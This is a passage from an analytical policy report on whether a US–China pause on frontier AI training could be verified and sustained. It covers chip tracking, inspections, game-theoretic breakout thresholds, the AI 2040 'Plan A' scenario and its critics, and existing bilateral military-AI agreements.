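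A developer seeking approval for a training run would show officials its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the developer was using only methods from an approved list, and then both would have to consent in writing.

A joint technical body would keep the records, organize inspections and propose new thresholds as the technology changed. An executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would oversee the body, and either country could veto the council's decisions. Each country's intelligence agencies would also check independently, using satellites, intercepted communications and other sources. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, so neither would have to rely on the body's own conclusions.

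The procedure for suspected secret sites is weaker. Either government could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council would first have to agree unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country still would not know what was at the site. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

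### Finding the chips

The draft would give each country 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to put it under monitoring. Smaller clusters take longer to train a model but are harder to find. The times in the table assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to do 10²⁴ operations | How easily could authorities find it? |
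|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easily, from satellite pictures and power use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easily, by the same means |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain; sales records and informants matter more |
| 100 | 4 months | With some difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

Satellite and power monitoring already work for the biggest data centers, as Cottier and Bye showed at Horinger. An intelligence agency would have sharper images than theirs, as well as infrared sensors. A government could try to hide a data center inside another industry that uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest checking that apparent aluminum smelters are real. Satellites are much less useful for small clusters, and they cannot show what any chip is doing.

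Inspectors on the ground could recognize a data center at once by its rows of servers and cooling equipment, but they would need to know where to look.

Inspectors could also record each new chip as it left the production line, follow it to a declared site and check that it stayed there. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and keep counting broken ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make the processors, memory and lithography machines. But the United States would also need inspectors inside the factories that make Huawei's chips, and China has built up that industry largely to escape American control.

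Chips already sold are a bigger problem, especially smuggled ones, which often lack accurate paperwork. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China implies that 2% of the smuggled chips, equivalent to about 13,000 H100s, could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about two months. Their owners would still have to hide a site large enough for satellites to spot, or split the work among several smaller sites. Barnett adds that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before it took effect.

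### Finding out what the chips are doing

A site the size of Horinger could exceed the training limit within a day, so monthly visits would be far too infrequent. Inspectors would need continuous evidence of what the chips were doing.

The most reliable method is to turn the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. This works today, but it would also shut down the chatbots and other services that run on those chips. The Institute for Progress warns that governments making an agreement now would probably have to rely on such shutdowns or on large-scale inspections. As a result, an agreement meant to slow AI down could end up stopping it.

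A less drastic option is to limit the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange data, whereas a few chips can answer a customer's question on their own. If inspectors replaced the fast cables between groups of chips with slow ones, a site could still serve customers but could not train large models efficiently. This depends on training continuing to need fast connections, but much training now consists of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and producing those attempts is a lot like ordinary use.

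Engineers could also attach meters that record power use, heat and network traffic, and use the readings to infer whether a site is training a model or serving customers. No customer data would leave the building, but an operator might disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one. Devices inside the chips could report more precisely and disable a chip remotely. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that it would take another two to five years to develop devices that could withstand tampering by a capable government. Even then, China might not trust them, because an American chip built to report on its user would add to the fears of tampering that the H200 had already raised.

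To audit a company's records, inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen jobs from its log and check that the results matched. They would also have to make sure the log was complete, by comparing the work in it with what the chips could have done in that time. The comparison would have to be very accurate to catch a run just over the limit, which would use only 0.4% of Horinger's capacity over ninety days. An operator could pass that off as idle time. A secret run on the scale of GPT-5's would use about a quarter of that capacity, which would be much harder to explain away.

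A more speculative idea is to let an AI system examine a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the rules, and then erase its memory. Both governments would first have to trust the same AI system.

According to the Institute for Progress, none of these new technologies is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. It wants CAISI and the AI industry to set up a consortium that would build a pilot data center with built-in verification, to test whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost. Teams would also compete on small clusters, with prizes for breaking a mock agreement undetected. Such tests matter because, as Barnett notes, the existing devices are mostly prototypes and demonstrations, while a treaty would expose them to attack by a government's best engineers.

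### Watching researchers

A limit on training would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on faster AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. There are few enough researchers to make this manageable, since the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. A government that recruited many of these people for a secret program would probably attract attention, but a handful working on a new idea might not.

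Insiders may be the best source on a secret project, because even a small one needs engineers, technicians and suppliers. The draft would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Using informants requires no new technology, but nobody can count on an engineer at a military laboratory to take the risk. The Soviet Union ran its secret biological weapons program for about 15 years before a defector revealed its scale.

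The draft's approach to research is already out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so they saw less need to monitor how people used those models. American laboratories have since handed a growing share of their research to AI. A research ban would now have to cover research by AI systems as well as people, and inspectors would have to monitor the use of finished models, which requires far fewer chips than training them.

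### Why checking gets harder every year

In August 2026 Barnett argued that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. One reason is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the speeds in the table above, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about two years to do as much computation as GPT-5's training required. After two years of improvement at the threefold rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. At the sixtyfold rate, they could do it in less than two weeks after one year of improvement.

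Negotiators would have to keep lowering the treaty's thresholds as fast as the computation needed to train a given model falls. If that falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2), and 16 H100s could train it in a week. Eventually, inspectors might have to worry about home computers. A research ban could slow this, but methods that were already public would remain available.

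Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centers, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and companies keep publishing ways to train one model across distant sites. A country could use those methods to split a forbidden training run among clusters too small to require declaration. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of undeclared clusters or by asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between them, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

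Nobody could verify that a laboratory had kept a promise to delete a dangerous model. The weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many machines. A halt would therefore leave each country with the models it already had, including those American companies have not released.

Barnett recommends that governments prepare now by requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He also wants to keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on chipmaking machines. That would make inspection easier, but it is also the policy China most resents. He concedes that nobody knows when it would become too late to act.

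### What inspectors would learn

Inspections can also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must make detection likely enough to discourage cheating without giving the other side information that would seriously weaken the inspected country. If no level of monitoring does both, the two governments cannot reach an agreement even when both would be better off with one.

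One of their examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programs. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

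AI companies' most valuable secrets are their model weights and training methods. An inspector who copied an American model's weights could give China the model, and even seeing the training code could help Chinese developers catch up. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices from a site and would keep governments from using models they had not trained. But they would also require the technical body to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, which seems to include the code and data that developers submit for approval. Negotiators would have to decide whether the protections or the sharing requirement took priority.

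China might refuse inspections for a different reason. An exact count of its chips would show the United States how well US export controls were working. Britain similarly opposed inspections between the world wars, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

A register of data centers would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because other countries could more easily disable the chips of a government that broke the treaty, but a government that feared sabotage would see it as a drawback.

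Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Meters and AI inspectors could do something similar for data centers, if engineers can make them reliable. Gan's model of a mutual pause includes the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the risk to security, so it probably makes an agreement look easier than it would be.

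### Why military uses are harder to check

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies and found that countries can limit a weapon most easily when it looks different from civilian products and has few other uses. Long-range missiles meet both conditions. A uranium plant can supply either reactors or bombs, but inspectors who visit one learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Governments have almost never agreed to limit a technology that looks civilian and is used throughout the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

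Inspectors can enforce a limit on the size of training runs without knowing what a model is for, because a large run needs thousands of chips whatever its purpose. Limits on military use would be harder to check. An army could make a model that picks out targets in drone footage by lightly retraining a commercial one, well below the draft's thresholds, and run it on a few chips in a truck. An inspector who opened the computer would find files much like those in a civilian system. To learn what they were for, the inspector would have to read the code, test it on military data and perhaps watch officers use it, which would also show the inspector how to fool the system. The army could load different software as soon as the inspector left.

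Large military data centers are a problem for limits on training too, because they could train a frontier model and neither country would trust a limit that left them out. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. But a government planning to cheat would probably choose such a site, and the monitoring devices are not ready. Satellite pictures, power lines and sales records could still provide some evidence that a base had no large cluster, without anyone going inside.

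Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict what AI does instead of which systems they possess. The two countries could, for instance, agree to keep AI-controlled drones out of certain waters, and each could watch for violations without seeing the other's code. But a government would discover a violation only after it had happened. If the two countries had promised to keep software from deciding on a nuclear launch, neither might be able to detect a violation until the other had launched its missiles.

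## When would both countries accept a mutual pause and keep to it?

Both the United States and China could gain from a mutual pause, and inspections would not have to be very effective to deter cheating. But if both countries kept adding chips during the pause, a secret project that began later would need less time to succeed. In an example from Gan, enough monitoring to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. The two governments would also have to agree on terms, and the United States would be least willing to make the concessions most likely to attract China.

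### How good the inspectors would have to be

In Gan's game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, and a country that advances alone gets 3.2. Suppose China announces a pause but keeps advancing in secret, a move known as a breakout. If the United States discovers this in time, it resumes its own work, and China gets only 1.0, the payoff from racing. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, a breakout is worth

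1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 3.2 − 2.2p

This falls below 2.5 once *p* is more than 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, so the threshold is the same for an American breakout.

Inspectors catch a breakout in time if they notice it within the response window, before China reaches the level at which American models stopped. At the start of the pause that window is 12 months, so inspectors could meet the threshold even if they needed 31 months on average to notice a breakout. At that threshold, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes would gain nothing on average by trying, but one that underrated the inspectors or liked to gamble might try anyway. Few American officials would be comfortable with that risk. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

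### What both countries would pay

According to Gan, a pause holds when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from the pause. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from pausing together and 1.0 from racing, a gain of 1.5. Of this, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money saved on development. At the start, enough monitoring to reach the 32% threshold costs each country 0.86, so both are better off pausing.

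The two countries would not pay for much more monitoring. If each spent its whole gain on it, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of catching an early breakout in time. On these numbers, monitoring that both countries would willingly fund can make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about half the time.

Monitoring also takes more effort as the pause goes on, because inspectors would have less time to find a new secret project. Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. A project that began in the second year would start from the same models as one that began on the first day, but it would have far more chips and would reach the American level sooner.

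| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What is left of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The loss from pausing reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race than keep pausing, even though the gap between their models is the same as on the first day.

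If negotiators wrote a single detection standard into the agreement, they could easily overlook that a breakout would take less time later in the pause. A promise to find any breakout within a year would be adequate at first. But a breakout that began in month 12 would succeed after 8.6 months, so inspectors who found it after ten months would have met the standard but been too late.

The date depends heavily on the details of the example.

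| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| China does as much safety research as the United States | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| China gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, not about 80% | 8.0 |
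| China gets 41% of its progress from diffusion | 2.5 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan uses the simulation of AI development to estimate that matching American safety work would cut the risk during a three-year pause by about a third. In the game, this raises each country's payoff for pausing from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries are willing to spend more on inspectors.

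The last two rows matter most for a deal with China. A comparison of the two countries' computing power suggested that China could catch up in eight or nine months rather than 12. In Gan's example, the pause would then end between the third month and the eighth.

The most direct remedy would be for both countries to stop adding chips, so that the window stops shrinking. But AI companies could not serve many more customers, and China would have to accept its present shortage of chips throughout the pause.

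### How far to trust the nineteen months

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that China would always have 12 months to respond to an American breakout. American compute would also grow during the pause, and if that growth shortened China's window too, the pause could fail after month 12.4.

Even a pause that meets Gan's condition might not hold, because good monitoring makes cooperation possible but mutual cheating can also be a stable outcome. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating, so both could sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and still race to develop AI.

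The threat to restart might also not be believable, especially from a government that greatly fears AI. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a much higher risk than in the game. With a risk that high, an American government that discovered a Chinese breakout would do better to stay paused than to join the race. China could predict this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and the threat becomes believable after about six months, but by month 10.4 monitoring is too expensive.

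Whether a pause holds also depends on what a country would gain from a breakout. In the simulation, even if China cheated throughout a three-year pause and overtook the United States, the United States would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. Gan's game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because China could use it before the United States caught up.

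Even if both countries kept to a pause, people would not necessarily be safe afterward. A two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends once one country has built that AI, but a 79% chance if the danger lasts until both have built it.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for a deal between the United States and China. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until 2035, pause at about the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20%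 chance of happening.

Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, though Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage of AI development. To sustain a pause this long, Plan A would leave a cheating country very few chips to use, by having both countries put their chips in data centers that the other could audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

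If that is right, a cheating country would advance much more slowly than Gan estimates, because Gan assumes it can use its whole research program. But the 98.5% figure looks optimistic for China, where smuggled chips made up about a third of computing power at the end of 2025. The figure also depends on monitoring devices that engineers have not finished.

A country could instead openly break the agreement by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centers. Tom Davidson describes this danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about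 two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The plan deals with this through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centers where its rival could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival. If the deal collapsed, Kokotajlo intends for both countries to lose the chips they had added since signing it and return to roughly where they started.

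Davidson doubts that either government would carry out a threat to destroy the other's data centers. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both countries fell back on the older chips they had kept in storage. China would therefore do better to race, unless its leaders were sure that a fast race would end in disaster for everyone. This threat and a threat to restart a race that nobody expects to survive are both weak because carrying them out would hurt the country that made them.

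Davidson would rather ban new data centers and chip factories first, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. This would leave less compute for a race if the deal failed. But secret projects can copy a method much more easily than they can obtain chips. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but notes that governments could add chips later, while they would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already paid for.

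### What China might ask for

A freeze at today's level would favor the United States by locking in its lead. Gan's main example leaves out this advantage because it assumes each country would have half of the control over AI, both in a pause and in a race. If China expected only 40% of the control, a mutual pause would be worth 2.14 to it instead of 2.5. The chance of detection needed to deter a Chinese breakout would rise from 32% to 43%, and the pause would fail after 2.9 months.

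China would therefore want something in return, and Plan A offers a great deal. Companies would have to publish their research methods, so Chinese developers could catch up. China would also gain chips. According to Davidson, its share of the world's compute would rise from 8% before the deal to 20% by 2040, while the United States' share would fall from 80% to 35%.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but worries that it would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft treaty, which would stop AI development for decades.

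Gan's formulas suggest that compensating China could help, within limits. If the United States gave China benefits worth 0.1 for as long as China complied, and lost the same amount itself, the pause would last until about month 22. If the benefits were worth 0.3, the United States would lose so much that it would be too tempted to cheat, and the pause would fail at once. The best concessions would benefit China much more than they hurt the United States.

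If the United States offered to sell China chips in return for a pause, American companies would earn revenue, but China could also catch up faster if it cheated, leaving the United States less time to respond. Access to American models would not add to China's computing power. The United States could cut off that access after a violation, which is why Chinese officials who want self-reliance would dislike the offer. A share of the revenue from American AI would raise fewer security problems, though it would be hard to get through Congress.

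China might also see no need for a deal. Alexander thinks it would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, and its leaders may not believe that a lead of several months in AI would let the United States dominate it. A Plan A author replied that the country falling behind will usually want a deal more, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. That is plausible, but the two governments might then never want a deal at the same time.

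The critique also points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. A government would hesitate to put its data centers within a rival's reach if disputes were settled this way. The plan's author replied that even a deal this loosely structured would be better than none, and invited proposals for a better one.

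### Other countries and open models

A deal could begin with the two leading countries, but Kokotajlo wants it to eventually include every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain. In Plan A, other countries follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but they have little real say in the decisions.

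Friedman notes that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage of their own, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The chip industry is easier to inspect because it depends on a few countries, but that also lets each of them delay an agreement.

Barnett thinks the United States and China could use diplomatic and economic pressure or the threat of force to manage a few countries that refused to join. But the limits would become unenforceable if those countries had enough untracked chips, and researchers could also move there. Davidson asks where Europe's data centers would go if Europe reached the frontier. If some were within China's reach and the rest within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop Europe from breaking out of the pause, and could not stop China and Europe if they broke out together.

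Open-weight models raise a different problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's advice that companies publish their methods but keep the weights of frontier models private. If those weights were public, a secret project could use the best model to speed up its own research, and anyone could remove the model's safeguards.

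This ban would hurt China more than the United States, because China's open models help it gain influence abroad. The author who answered the critique said Plan A would still work without the ban. Negotiators could therefore trade it away, but each new open model would then give secret projects everywhere a better starting point.

### Whether each government could bind its own side

An American president could not carry out Plan A alone. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts would hear the companies' claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. An executive agreement would not need the Senate's consent, but the next president could drop it.

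The Chinese government can direct companies and build infrastructure more easily than the American government can. But Friedman thinks it is much less suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure of work linked to the military, and limits on the Party's power that foreigners would believe. In Friedman's view, Plan A assumes that the American government can command industry as China's does and that China would be as open to audits as America. *Local detours on a narrow path* likewise concludes that a treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI would probably struggle in China because it relies on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

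The leaders of both countries could order their armed forces to stop training large models. Convincing the other side that the order covered everything would be harder because, as Barnett notes, a state may refuse to open its military data centers and classified research programs even if it has nothing to hide.

Friedman would start with narrower obligations in return for conditional relief from export controls. For example, the two countries could notify each other about large civilian data centers and let inspectors into some of them. These steps would not pause AI development, but officials would find out whether they could get their own companies and agencies to comply before much depended on their compliance.

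### What would end the pause

If one country cheats, the other has to restart quickly. A one-month delay between discovery and restart makes Gan's pause end at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. But Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real inspectors might have only an unclear satellite image and a nervous informant. Friedman wants third parties to settle disputes and countries to give notice before they withdraw. Those rules would make a false alarm less likely to end the pause, but they would also give a real cheater more time.

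A fixed end date limits the damage from cheating, because a breakout that needs eight months cannot succeed if both countries will restart in six. This is another argument for short pauses, each renewed only if inspections have gone well. Gan's model does not cover renewals, though Gan suggests they could make cooperation easier by giving each country more to lose. Renewals would also give each government regular chances to leave.

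Neither a violation nor a set date shows whether it is safe to continue. Under Plan A, the countries wait until they are very confident that their AI systems will do what people intend. In the scenario, this happens around 2040, but they could extend the pause indefinitely. Kokotajlo is not sure that even a decade would be enough. The two governments might also interpret the same safety evidence differently, because the one that expected to gain more from restarting would have a reason to find it reassuring.

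Waiting is also risky, because agreements tend to collapse. The AI Futures Project rejected a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, mainly because it thought the deal could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. Its own proposal, Plan A, may not be much more durable. Friedman reports that the group estimates a 48% chance that Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

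### Would a deal tie only the United States?

Many Americans would expect China to sign an agreement and ignore it. Courts, journalists and company employees who can speak out would make it hard for the United States to run a large secret project, and China has fewer of these checks. The Soviet Union also set a precedent by signing the ban on biological weapons shortly before it expanded its own program.

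The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win under Plan A at less than 10%, too low to be worth trying. But a commenter on its blog objected that signing and cheating would slow the Americans down, which might be all China wanted, even if its secret project did not win.

Suppose the delay to American AI raised China's payoff in Gan's game from 1.0 to 1.6 when the United States discovers a breakout in time. The chance of detection needed to deter China would then rise from 32% to 44%. If getting caught were worth as much to China as complying, no inspectors could deter a breakout.

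The United States would also have to decide whether to take the risk of signing. If China complies, the United States gets 2.5, minus 0.86 for monitoring. If China cheats, the United States gets 1.0 when it finds out in time and 0.6 when it doesn't, again minus the 0.86. At the 32% detection rate, signing is better than racing only if American officials are at least 64% sure that China will comply.

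In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi lists "China would never do it" among the most common objections to the plan, right after "America would never do it". Chinese officials would have their own reasons to be suspicious, because American companies have far more chips and already have stronger models than the ones they have released. By Gan's numbers, Chinese officials would also need to be at least 64% sure that the United States would keep to the pause before they signed.

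## What limits on AI have the two governments accepted so far?

The United States and China have jointly accepted one clear limit on AI, agreeing in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Two months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding on military AI, which Beijing does not appear to have confirmed. None of these steps limits the training of frontier models or provides for inspections.

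| Date | Step | United States | China | Could others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Revised Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons | Adopted them | Not involved | No |
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Joined | Joined | It required nothing specific |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Wrote it | Did not join | No |
| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Joined | Did not join | No |
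| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed | No |
| February 2026 | Principles on military AI, A Coruña | Did not join | Did not join | No |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Each would notice if the other stopped attending, but not if it hid an incident |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Announced it | Has not publicly confirmed it | No |

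### Rules for military AI

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never specified what level is appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

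The directive may delay a particular weapon, but it has not reduced the department's demand for autonomous weapons. Seven months after the revision, the department announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones and other systems within two years. Its stated purpose was to offset China's advantage in numbers.

In 2023 the State Department also wrote a Political Declaration for other countries to join. Members promise to test their military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Almost 60 countries have joined, but China and Russia have not. The first version, published in February, included a promise of human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped that promise from the final version in November.

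At United Nations talks in 2018, China's diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once started, which hardly any army would want. Like the United States, China proposed a rule that its own programs already satisfied.

Support from both countries for international principles has since weakened. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. China sent officials but did not endorse the blueprint.

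At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 non-binding principles on subjects such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the United States had promoted much the same ideas three years earlier. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because governments do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

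### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the risks of advanced AI and its misuse, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American export controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase close to one in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had launched the year before.

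The Lima agreement is the best example so far of China following American restraint on AI. The United States, Britain and France had each promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China agreed about six months later. It had just declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, perhaps because it objected to other parts of that document or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

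But both countries gave up very little by making this promise, because neither was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. The promise is also narrower than the 2022 American policy, which required a human in the loop for actions that inform or carry out a president's decision. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still analyze radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation.

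The two governments have agreed on even less about civilian AI. At a British summit in November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not commit anyone to slow down. In February 2025, China signed a broad statement on AI at a summit in Paris, and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the delegates against excessive regulation.

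### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The first item in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) is a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had moved AI toward "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The American specialists DigiChina consulted were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

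Each side took the talks as a sign of its own strength. Bessent attributed them to the American lead, while Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared falling behind, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. The commentators pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. The planned agenda covered both the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, where the Americans had a complaint about copying.

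Trade officials did the preparation. On 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The state media account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early about threats.

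Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
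| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the two texts are almost identical. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the dialogue is about machines far more capable than people. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government did not use it in its own text. The difference is small, but it shows that an American announcement can report agreement on a point that the Chinese one omits.

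The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but thought working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel could do

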